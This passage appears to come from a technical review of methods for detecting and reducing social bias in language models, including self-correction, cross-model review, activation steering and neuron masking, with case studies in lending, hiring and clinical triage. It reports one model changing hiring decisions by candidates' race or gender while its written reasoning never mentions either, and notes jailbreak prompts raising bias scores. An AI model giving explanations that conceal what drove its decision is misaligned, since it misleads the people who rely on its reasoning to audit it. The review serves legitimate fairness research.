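Most of the improvement comes from better direct answers rather than self-correction. The fully trained model scores 4.6 points higher than the original Qwen3-8B, and 4.2 of those points are already there when it answers without a review. Training mainly stopped the review from lowering the score.

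The large losses before training may not reflect self-reinforcing bias either. About nine-tenths of Qwen3-8B's loss came from three tests, on predicting income, judging credit and recognising toxic comments. The toxic comment test has only two options, yet the model's accuracy fell from 72% to 21%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the model refused to answer, gave unreadable answers or switched most of its answers to the opposite option, rather than that its stereotypes built on one another. It lost only about 4 points on BBQ and none on CrowS-Pairs.

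Feng and colleagues also trained a control model on the same unbiased answers but without the self-correction exercises. It averaged 78.3 when answering directly and lost 34.1 points when asked to review its answers. On BBQ, where each question has three options, its score fell from 94% to 24%. The exercises are clearly necessary for this kind of review, but they may partly teach the model how to respond to the review instruction. With four other review prompts, the fully trained model's average fell by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

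The best evidence about the loop comes from 1,000 BBQ questions without planted stereotypes. Training reduced wrong answers from 89 to 26, a drop of 71%, but the share of reasoning steps that relied on a stereotype fell only from 9.3% to 8.0%. The model might have learned to reach fair answers in spite of stereotyped steps, which would be a real improvement. It might also have learned which answers BBQ expects, since it had trained on 10,000 questions from that benchmark.

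A more direct test is to plant a stereotype, ask for a correction, and measure how far the model's score falls. On BBQ, the score fell 2.2 points for the model with self-correction training and 4.9 for the control. On CrowS-Pairs, which was not part of the training, it fell 5.8 points for the self-correction model and 3.3 for the control. The CrowS-Pairs test had only 380 questions, so this difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the claim that the skill carries over to new material.

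Feng and colleagues also report success with Llama-3.1-8B, but its scores after training match those of Qwen3-8B to the decimal on nearly every benchmark. Two different models are very unlikely to produce such a match, so these results can't count as independent confirmation.

Researchers could test whether training breaks the loop by planting one stereotyped step and counting the stereotyped steps that follow, before and after training. A lower count after training would show that the planted step had less influence on later ones, which a better final score would not show.

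### A fresh copy or a different model

Another option is to move the review to a new conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the work for errors, either in the original conversation or in a new one. A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added reviewers from other developers. The table gives each reviewer's F1, a score that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct.

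| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same conversation, first review | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% |
| New conversation, text and original request | 23.8% |
| New conversation, text only | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1–32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8–29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0–27.0% |

Only the second review in the same conversation was significantly worse than the text-only review in a new conversation. An earlier version of *Cross-Context Review* also reported that the text-only review was clearly better than the first review in the same conversation, but that result came from one of three runs. Song later excluded a run of same-conversation reviews because its records could not be verified, and the difference was no longer significant.

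This seems at odds with Khullar and colleagues, whose models rated patches much more accurately in a new conversation. A likely reason is that Song planted the errors after the model had written the text, so the model was reviewing mistakes it had not made. Khullar and colleagues found that models show little leniency toward such mistakes, so Song's experiment may underestimate how much a new conversation helps a model judge its own.

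Two different reviewers found more errors than the same reviewer used twice. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. These figures come from Claude's best run, but across all the runs mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, compared with 30% to 43% for Claude pairs. The advantage over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was only 4 percentage points and not significant, so Song can't tell whether the gain came from using different models or from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

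The best reviewer also depended on the material. On code, a fresh copy of Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 at most 37.2%, but on tutorials GPT-5.4 reached 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. An outside model also makes its own mistakes, such as reporting that a tool doesn't exist when the model has just never encountered it. Song is the only author of both papers, neither paper has been peer reviewed, and all the texts were in Korean.

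A fresh copy of the model can still be influenced by the first model's guess if it reads the finished answer. In triage, it would see "panic attack" and the arguments for it, even without the rest of the conversation. To prevent this, a hospital could give the copy only the nurse's notes and measurements, ask it for a triage level, and send the case to a clinician if that level differs from the first model's.

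This would not remove a bias from the model's training, since both copies would respond the same way to the patient's sex or the nurse's wording. A different model might not help either. In the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, most models were biased in the same direction, so two models could easily agree because they share a bias.

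## Editing activations to reduce a bias

An activation edit changes the numbers a model computes while it works on a case, so it acts on a bias more directly than a review does. The trained weights stay the same, so whoever runs the model can switch the edit on for one decision and off for the next. Users of most commercial models can't make these edits because they don't have access to the activations.

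### Adding, projecting, fixing and masking

Three of the four common edits use a direction $v$ along which the bias varies, such as the mean difference between biased and unbiased activations. Steering subtracts a multiple of this direction from the activation $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha v$$

Projection removes only the part of $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

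Mean-ablation, which Armstrong applied to the commitment direction, sets that part to its average on ordinary cases instead of zero.

Masking doesn't need a direction. It works inside the MLP, which first computes a long list of numbers called neurons and then combines them into an adjustment to the residual stream. Masking multiplies each neuron $n_i$ by a gate $g_i$ between 0 (switched off) and 1 (unchanged):

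$$\tilde n_i = g_i\, n_i$$

The invented triage probe shows how the first three differ. Its direction was $v = (3, -1)$, and its score was $v \cdot h$. For patient 2, the activation $h$ was (5, 3) with the remark about a dreadful week at work and (2, 4) without it. The average score without the remark was 3.

| Edit | With the remark | Score | Without the remark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3) | 12 | (2, 4) | 2 |
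| Subtract $v$ once | (2, 4) | 2 | (−1, 5) | −8 |
| Project $v$ out | (1.4, 4.2) | 0 | (1.4, 4.2) | 0 |
| Fix the score at 3 | (2.3, 3.9) | 3 | (2.3, 3.9) | 3 |

Subtracting $v$ moves every activation by the same amount. This turns the activation with the remark into exactly the one without it, but it also pushes an activation that needed no correction to −8, far below any patient in the example. Projection gives the same result with or without the remark, so it removes the remark's effect along this direction, together with every other difference. Patients 1 and 3 scored 1 and 6 without the remark, and projection would erase that difference even if it reflected something real about their symptoms. Mean-ablation would erase it too, although it leaves the score at a value the later layers normally receive.

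### Choosing the layer, strength and position

An edit needs to come late enough for the model to have computed the biased property and early enough for the remaining layers to use the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) edits at layer 40 because its probe was accurate there and half the layers were still to come. *The Value Axis* (2026), which steers models along a direction for whether they are on the right track, reports consistent effects across the middle and late layers.

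*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how an edit does little if it is too weak and makes the text incoherent if it is too strong. At strengths in between, models sometimes corrected themselves while the edit was still being applied, so an edit can also stop working partway through an answer.

Stronger steering can have a larger effect on the targeted trait but also damage the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo, an open model, towards stories with more social events. At a strength of 16, the stories' average score for social events rose by 17 percentage points. At 32, it rose by 26 points, but 8 of 100 stories had disruptive repetition, 5 degenerated and 7 contained no events.

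A steering strength that works in one model can be far too weak in another, because the same vector has less effect when the activations are large. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), one setting needed proportionally stronger steering for this reason. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) therefore scales the vector to length 1, tries a range of strengths, and measures both the bias and the model's accuracy at each.

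The edit can apply to a single token, such as the last one in the prompt, or to every token the model reads and writes. An edit at a single token affects later tokens only through attention, so its influence may fade. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times and found that the effect of steering lasted about 32 tokens. An answer in triage could be many times longer.

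Even with good settings, a direction that detects a problem may be useless for correcting it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along the direction of a probe that detects made-up facts, at six strengths per model, and no false answer became correct. The study edited only one token position in one layer, so a broader edit might have done better. But a probe can pick up anything that accompanies an error, including things that don't cause it.

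Random directions can also change behaviour, so Armstrong used one as a control. In the story experiment, steering along a random direction lowered the score for social events.

### A smaller bias score in CogBias

*CogBias* steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B away from bias directions it had found using contrasting guidance. It edited the activations at every token and measured a bias score, the share of responses that met the definition of bias for a given family. A response to a social question, for example, was biased if it gave a definite answer when the correct one was "cannot be determined". This table shows the settings the researchers judged best.

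| Family | Average fall in bias score | Llama: layer, strength | Qwen: layer, strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 27.9% | 15, 2.6 | 0, 3.0 |
| Information processing | 28.4% | 10, 3.0 | 0, 3.0 |
| Social | 29.7% | 15, 1.7 | 10, 0.4 |
| Response | 26.0% | 15, 1.6 | 10, 0.3 |

The reductions ranged from 26% to 32% across both models. The researchers conclude that judgement and information-processing biases need strong edits in early layers, while social and response biases need only gentle edits in middle layers. This describes Qwen well, but only partly fits Llama, where the strengths differ in the same way but judgement and social biases have the same best layer. "Middle" is relative, because both models have 80 layers and the detailed search stopped at layer 15.

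Each of the four edits changed Llama's average score on 25 benchmarks of general ability by less than one point. Qwen's average fell by 19.0 points with the judgement edit and 10.8 with the information-processing edit, but only 0.3 and 1.1 with the other two. Its largest loss on a single benchmark was 50.5 points on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, so a hospital that used such an edit to reduce bias in a triage model could also leave the model with much less medical knowledge.

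Llama's good benchmark result comes from much weaker edits than those in the table. The researchers used a strength of 0.1, which lowered Llama's bias score by only 5% to 9%. There is no evidence that Llama keeps its abilities at the strengths that reduced bias by more than a quarter, and an early trial suggests that it does not. In that trial, accuracy on ten questions such as "What is the capital of France?" fell from 100% to 7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0.

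The learned bias directions did barely better than random ones. At a strength of 1.5, the learned directions lowered the bias score by an average of 0.12 and random directions by 0.11. None of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and random directions did slightly better in three of them. A direction learned from one family of biases worked almost as well on the others.

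The researchers acknowledge that these results could be explained by any large enough disturbance lowering the bias score. A model whose output is nonsense can't choose the stereotyped option, so it may count as unbiased. In the early trial, strengths between 3 and 8 reduced every bias score to zero. The researchers still argue that the learned directions capture something real, citing the directions' overall advantage of 1.6%, but that is very little support for the claim that steering removed specific biases.

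### Comparison with a debiasing instruction

For some biases, an instruction in the prompt worked better than steering. The researchers measured response bias by position independence, which is 100% if the model picks the first option half the time and 0% if it always picks the first option. An instruction to ignore irrelevant features raised this measure by 40.5 points. Accuracy on social questions rose by 5.9 points, but information-processing biases barely changed.

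The same kind of instruction made judgement biases worse overall, but the effect varied widely between biases. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on framing effects and 7.7 on the illusion of control. It fell by 16.6 points on mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose) and 19.6 on the disposition effect (selling investments that have gained while keeping those that have lost).

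The paper recommends using instructions to reduce response and social biases. For judgement and information-processing biases, it recommends steering, as long as somebody monitors the model's abilities. The results support the first recommendation, but the second is harder to defend because steering damaged Qwen most when used against judgement and information-processing biases.

### Edits triggered by a probe

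An edit that is always on also changes activations that were fine, like the one pushed to −8 in the triage example. With a trigger, the model subtracts $v$ only if the probe's score exceeds the threshold of 8. It would correct the activation that scored 12 and leave the one that scored 2 unchanged. It would also fail to correct the activation for one of the probe's two test patients, because that activation scored only 7 with the remark.

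*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) edits activations to reduce bias in six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A logistic-regression probe uses the last token's activation in a layer between 13 and 15 to estimate the probability that the answer will be unbiased. If that probability is below 50%, the method adds a debiasing vector calculated from 110 pairs of prompts.

Accuracy on BBQ rose in all six models, for example from 71% to 90% in Llama-3-8B and from 32% to 46% in Llama-2-7B. CrowS-Pairs scores, which measure the preference for stereotyped sentences, started at about 70 and fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points.

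The probe's training data may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues trained it on questions from BBQ, used more of them to select the layer, and took the 110 pairs from the same benchmark. In their example pair, one prompt ends with the stereotyped option and the other with "not enough information". The vector may therefore push the model towards "not enough information" rather than away from stereotypes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because about half of BBQ's questions do contain enough information, and a model that always chose "not enough information" could not have reached 90%.

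The printed formula subtracts unbiased activations from biased ones and adds the result, which would increase the bias. The text describes a vector that points the other way, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, used a trigger to correct mathematical errors in Llama-3-8B. Their method compares the model's activations at consecutive tokens. If the activation suddenly points in nearly the opposite direction and the next-token prediction is also uncertain, the method deletes the last token, adds a steering vector and generates the token again. It selects the vector from a set of 142, which they derived by comparing activations in wrong solutions with those in correct ones.

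| Method | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 28.8% |
| Instruction to check each step | 19.8% |
| One fixed vector, always on | 29.0% |
| Majority vote over 16 attempts | 36.2% |
| Triggered rollback and steering | 44.0% |

Gupta and Kumar conclude that detecting the error is essential, because steering all the time had no effect. But the always-on version also used a single vector instead of choosing among 142, and it never deleted a token, so detection may not explain the different results.

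The trigger was a weak predictor of wrong answers. In a test on 200 problems, it flagged 26.7% of those the model got wrong and 22% of those it got right. The model got about 78% of the flagged problems wrong, compared with 71% of all problems. These flagging rates are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where 62% of problems triggered at least one rollback.

The method also used about three times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Rollbacks added few of these, since there were only 1.6 per problem on average and each repeated a single token. The edited solutions must therefore have been much longer, and the extra length could account for some of the improvement. There was no gain on AIME, a harder set of problems.

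Errors were easiest to detect at layer 14, but running the whole method at that layer gave an accuracy of only 29.2%, compared with 44.0% at layer 16. Gupta and Kumar infer that detection and correction work best at different depths. However, they calculated the steering vectors at layer 16, so the vectors may not have suited layer 14.

*VERS* (2026) contains a better test of whether a probe's timing helps. Researchers steered reasoning models to spend less time on doubts and used a probe to pause the steering where a useful check might be about to start. As a control, they paused it at random points. Accuracy was 86.75% with the probe and 87.75% with random pauses, so the probe's timing gave no benefit.

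### Text written before the edit

Suppose the triage monitor raises the alarm only after the model has written "probably a panic attack" and explained away the pulse. An edit that starts at this point changes the activations of new tokens, but not the information the model has already stored from earlier tokens for attention to use. Even if the model recomputed that information with the edit switched on, the words would still be in the text and could lead even an unbiased model to favor a panic attack.

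| Correction | What can still influence the triage level |
|---|---|
| Edit new tokens only | The guess, its explanation and their stored activations |
| Edit, and recompute the earlier tokens | The words of the guess and its explanation |
| Delete the guess but keep later text | The explanation built on the guess |
| Delete everything from the guess onwards and regenerate | The original bias, which may produce the same guess again |
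| Delete everything from the guess onwards and regenerate with the edit on | Whatever part of the bias the edit misses |

Deletion can also discard correct observations, and writing a new answer takes time. Regenerating without editing the activations may not fix the errors. When Wu and Xiao tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on redefined words, it repeated some of its errors in all ten fresh attempts.

*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) provides evidence that the surrounding text affects whether a model corrects its errors. Diffusion language models fill in masked positions over several passes and can reopen filled positions. A probe separated wrong puzzle entries from right ones with an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the model's own confidence. But the model rarely corrected the wrong entries when it predicted them again with the rest of the text unchanged.

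Reopening the reasoning written after the first error helped somewhat. The best fixed rule for how far to go back repaired 13 puzzles, while using the answer key to choose the best point for each puzzle repaired 15. The researchers recommend regenerating a whole region of text and judging the alternatives by the final outcome.

In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a separate checker verifies mathematical claims while the model is still writing. If a claim fails, the method deletes everything after the faulty step, adds a sentence such as "Let me redo that step" and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per question. The faulty step stays in the text so that the correction can refer to it.

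This may be less suitable for stereotypes than for arithmetic, because no calculation can establish whether a patient's sex influenced the phrase "probably a panic attack". A model may also question a stereotype and then justify it, as in Feng and colleagues' tests, so deleting the biased step as well may be safer.

### Masking neurons over several turns

A bias that seems to be gone after one answer may return later in the conversation. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* therefore tests its masking method over several turns. In these conversations, the model would refuse a biased question asked on its own, but the user spreads subtle cues across several messages.

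The researchers choose in advance which neurons are candidates for masking. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Claude as a second judge, scores how biased each response is. The researchers then use integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's contribution to a result by adding up the effect of raising its activation in small steps from a baseline. They calculate one contribution for the current turn and another for influence carried over from earlier turns. The candidates are the neurons with the largest contributions, mainly those in the last 40% of the layers.

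During a conversation, the gate depends on the bias score $S_t$ at turn $t$ and on a memory score $C_t$, which measures how far earlier bias persists:

$$g_t = \sigma(S_t + 0.8\,C_t)$$

As printed, the formula does the opposite of what the paper describes. If both scores run from 0 to 1, the gate is 0.50 when there is no bias and 0.86 when both scores are at their maximum, so it would suppress the neurons least when the bias is worst. The researchers presumably used a version with the sign reversed. The judge works only offline, so in live use the method has to rely on stored masks and thresholds instead of having the judge score each reply. This keeps the method fast, adding about 1.3 milliseconds per turn.

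In the largest model tested, Mistral-Small-3.2 with 24 billion parameters, masking lowered the bias score for all three attributes the paper reports.

| Attribute | Before masking | After masking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 38.29 | 23.38 | 39% |
| Gender | 33.04 | 26.42 | 20% |
| Appearance | 31.72 | 21.95 | 31% |

The smaller Mistral-7B also improved on five of six types of conversation. But its bias score rose from 22.5 to 29.4 on the sixth, which uses jailbreak techniques (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

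Permanently switching off the selected neurons reduced bias the most at first, but the answers became shorter, vaguer and often off-topic. They scored 0.61 for factual knowledge, compared with 0.93 for the adjustable mask. This suggests that the neurons contribute to ordinary answers as well as biased ones. The reduction in bias is somewhat less certain, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the main judge both for choosing the neurons and for scoring the results.

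The bias score rose from turn to turn, though more slowly with masking. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a self-reinforcing bias, since the others score single answers, finished texts or solutions to problems. But the user's messages also supply new cues each turn, which could raise the score even if the model's earlier replies had no influence.

Researchers could separate the two by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones, both with and without masking. Suppose that, without masking, 40% of replies at the fifth turn are biased when the model sees its own earlier replies, and 25% when it sees neutral ones. The loop then accounts for 15 percentage points. If masking lowered the two figures to 24% and 9%, the gap would still be 15 points, so masking would have reduced bias without weakening the loop. If it lowered them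 to 24% and 22%, the gap would be only 2 points, so masking would have nearly eliminated the loop, and most of the remaining bias would come from the user's cues or the model's training.

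## Evidence from lending, hiring and medicine

Researchers have looked for hidden bias in language models that decide who gets a mortgage or a job interview, and in models that diagnose patients. The lending and hiring studies examine single decisions, so they cover biases inside a model but not self-reinforcing ones. Some of the medical studies follow a model over several turns, but they record only its answers, not its activations.

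### Equal approval rates for mortgages

Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, and the model had to answer A to approve the loan or B to deny it. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. Chance could easily produce such a difference (p = 0.83). The model approved more loans as credit scores rose, so its decisions did depend on the content of the applications.

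An audit of these decisions would find no racial bias. To test whether the growing difference between the two groups' average activations could still affect a decision, the researchers multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the model's activations, one layer at a time. In a random sample of 100 pairs, the model had originally approved 32 of the applications with White names. At the highest multiplier, pushing the activations for these applications towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials.

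The same push in early or late layers had little effect. Pushing applications with Black names towards the White average also had much less effect, and the model still denied most of those it had denied before. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a hidden bias that works in one direction and that an auditor could not detect from the model's decisions.

Qwen2.5-14B also treated the two groups alike, and its internal difference also grew across the layers. But steering affected applications with Black names most, the reverse of the result in Gemma, and it worked in later layers.

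Steering did not reliably change decisions in Llama-3.1-8B. In the layers where it had an effect, the model gave less than half of its probability to A and B combined, the only two answers its instructions allowed. Steering had evidently damaged the model's ability to answer.

### What the steering experiment can establish

At layer 24, multiplying the difference by 40 raises it from about 1% to about 40% of the activation's length, far more than a change of name normally produces. The experiment therefore shows that the model would deny these loans if the difference were many times larger, but it doesn't show that the actual difference affects any loan. The 22 pairs with different decisions split almost evenly, which suggests that the actual difference has little effect.

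A push of this size might change decisions whatever its direction. In *CogBias*, random directions lowered the bias score almost as much as the learned ones did. Tripathy and Buckmann report no test with a random vector of the same length. Their placebo test used the average difference between applications whose names came from the same racial group. It changed far fewer decisions, but the placebo vectors were much shorter and the researchers used the same multipliers for both, so the placebo moved the activations less. A fair comparison would scale both to the same length.

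The same problem affects a test in which they took the difference vector from a late layer and added it at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a multiplier of 10 was enough to turn every approval into a denial. They infer that the model keeps strengthening the racial signal in its late layers but has learned not to use it there. However, the vector from layer 46 is longer than the one from layer 24. Suppose their lengths are 1,200 and 300. Multiplying the longer vector by 10 then gives the same length as multiplying the shorter one by 40, so similar effects would be unsurprising. Steering may also fail in late layers because few layers are left to act on the change.

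One comparison used a vector of the same length. The researchers pushed approved applications with Black names towards the White average by reversing the original vector's sign. This had much less effect, so the vector's length can't be the whole explanation.

But that result isn't evidence of asymmetry either. If moving towards the Black average lowers the chance of approval, moving the other way should raise it, so an application the model has already approved should stay approved. The table compares these predictions with the results from Gemma.

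| Name and original decision | Push towards | Expected result | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, approved | Black average | Denials | Almost all became denials |
| Black, approved | White average | No change | Much less effect |
| White, denied | Black average | No change | Little effect |
| Black, denied | White average | Approvals | Little effect |

Only the last row is surprising, and it may have an ordinary explanation. The model denied nearly three-quarters of all applications, many of them presumably from people with very low credit scores. Those denials would be harder to overturn than approvals close to the borderline. Researchers could check this by comparing approvals and denials that the model made with equal confidence.

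Tripathy and Buckmann also interpret the fall in the racial difference at the last layer as a final safeguard against bias, but the fall may be a side effect of the software they used. The Hugging Face library normally returns the last layer's activations after a rescaling that changes their overall size. If the model had removed the racial difference there, the paired activations should have become more alike, but their cosine similarity fell slightly.

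Sparse autoencoders did not help explain the difference. The researchers applied them at four layers and looked for the features that varied most with the applicant's race, after controlling for income, credit score and the other facts. None of the top features was related to race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it, at about 16,000 features each.

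They also found that someone who wanted the model to discriminate could make it do so by changing its instructions or retraining it slightly. They recommend that auditors examine a model's activations as well as its decisions. Both researchers work at the Bank of England, but the paper is a preliminary draft and does not represent the Bank's views.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

A hidden bias would matter more if it affected decisions without anybody editing the activations. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that ordinary details about an employer could bring out such a bias. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

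These instructions worked when the prompt contained little more than the résumé. Interview rates for Black and White candidates were within 2 percentage points of each other in all four open models. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was between 6 and 9 points.

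All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. When the researchers removed the passages on Meta's page about people from varied backgrounds, the gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same size, so those passages are probably not the main cause of the gaps in those models.

The gap disappeared when the researchers asked these models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision. It came back when they added to the prompt that only candidates in the top 10% should get an interview. They ran that test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate.

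With a less selective instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, it accepted a candidate named Tamika Williams, who had about 20 years of government and military experience, despite some formatting problems in the résumé. It rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, partly because of the formatting.

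To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models. They used a separate set of short, artificial scenarios to find directions for race and gender. At every token and layer, they set the activation's component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. In the invented triage probe, where the average score was 13 with the remark about work and 3 without it, this would set every patient's score to 8.

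The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names and the only clue to race was a college alumni group, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. The directions had come from different texts with more explicit clues, so the edit evidently acted on something more general than particular names.

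Setting the components to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Setting them to the midpoint also did some damage, but much less. The table shows the models' scores on the MMLU knowledge questions and the share of candidates they accepted in the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
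| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't fully explain the rise in acceptance in Gemma-3 12B, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. If two groups of equal size differ by 10 points, and the edit raises the lower group to the higher group's level, overall acceptance rises by 5 points. The largest gap under any single instruction in the study was about 15 points, so closing it this way would raise acceptance by about 7.5 points. Acceptance rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient for some other reason. In triage, an edit with a similar side effect might lead the model to treat men and women alike but assign too many or too few patients to level 2.

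These results are better evidence than the mortgage experiment that a model can decide fairly in a simple test and still have an internal bias. Realistic text brought out the bias, and an edit aimed at race and gender largely removed it. The mortgage applications contained only a name and five facts, so approval rates might not stay equal in fuller applications either.

The two studies, which both tested Gemma-3-12B, also suggest that the direction of a racial bias depends on the task. The model favoured Black candidates in the hiring test with realistic details, but an exaggerated push towards the average for Black applicants made it deny mortgages. The racial difference alone is therefore not enough to predict whom the model would favour.

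Karvonen and Marks also tried to use activations to predict which models would become biased in realistic tests. Models with more race and gender features among those that influenced the decision tended to show larger gaps later. But the researchers had few models and many possible ways to run the analysis, so they warn that the pattern may be due to chance. They could not consistently predict which of the four instructions would fail.

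### Race and gender in clinical notes

Medical models can also represent a patient's race and gender in ways that affect their answers. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for these representations in OLMo-7B, an open model. They first asked it to invent patients with particular diseases. It made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%.

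The researchers then took the MLP's output at the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied it into layer 18 at the last token of the disease's name. Copying it at its original strength didn't change the patient's gender, but copying it at twice the strength or more made every patient male. The rest of the description stayed much the same. Race was harder to change. Copying into several neighbouring layers worked better than copying into one, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

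Next, they used the method on hospital notes for 1,000 women with anxiety. They removed words that revealed the patient's gender, assigned a gender or race by editing the model's activations, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for White ones. These averages come from four versions of the question, and the racial gap in particular varied a lot between them.

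The experiment shows only that gender affects the model's answer. The gender gap isn't necessarily a bias, because doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to search two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for features that could predict whether a hospital discharge summary was about a Black or a White patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

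In the smaller model, this feature was active on the words "African American" and on conditions more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. A hospital would want to know about this kind of association, and the autoencoders revealed it without anyone having to suspect it first.

Features need labels that fit medical text. One feature had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the hospital notes it was often active on heart valve replacements. A hospital that relied on the public labels could easily overlook a feature that mattered. The researchers had another language model write new labels from clinical examples.

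They then strengthened the race feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models' explanations never gave race as a reason.

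This comparison with another feature makes the result more convincing than steering in one direction alone would. But Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers without making the text too unnatural. The increases therefore show how much the feature can change an answer, but don't estimate the bias in ordinary use.

### Why removing race features barely helped

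Ahsan and Wallace also tried to reduce bias by switching the feature off. They first asked the models to invent patients with three conditions and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | Model size | Black patients, no change | With an instruction against stereotypes | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
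| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Here the edit did better than the instruction. The researchers then tested the edit on tasks closer to clinical work. In some, the model read a patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. In others, it decided whether to give a patient pain medication. Each case had two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race.

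Race affected the answers in all five combinations of model and task. The differences ranged from 0.15 to 0.51 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to between 54% and 62%. The favoured group varied. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

This time the researchers switched off all the race-related features they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This made no difference in three of the five combinations, but reduced the gap for uterine fibroids by 0.05, from 0.51, and the gap for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03, from 0.18. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap substantially in four combinations, but overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

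Internal edits worked in hiring, where instructions failed, but the reverse happened here. This may be because the edits were quite different. Karvonen and Marks acted on one race direction and one gender direction in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace switched off a handful of features in a middle layer. Ahsan and Wallace also tried five layers without success, but a set of features may miss much of what a direction captures. They suggest another explanation, that a complex medical note mixes race with clinical facts, so an edit can't remove one without the other. Testing the hiring study's edit on the same notes would help to decide between these explanations.

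In hiring, debiasing instructions failed when the prompt included pages of realistic detail about a company. The medical prompts included real clinical notes but no comparable detail about the hospital, such as its policies or bed shortages. An instruction that works in these shorter prompts might fail in a hospital's full prompt.

Two studies report similar difficulties with medical errors rather than biases. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that probes could recognise failures in Llama and Qwen models, but a fixed steering vector could not correct them. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also concludes that internal methods failed to correct errors that the models' activations represented almost perfectly. One of its two models, Steerling-8B, even passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers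 can adjust directly.

### Holding on to an early diagnosis

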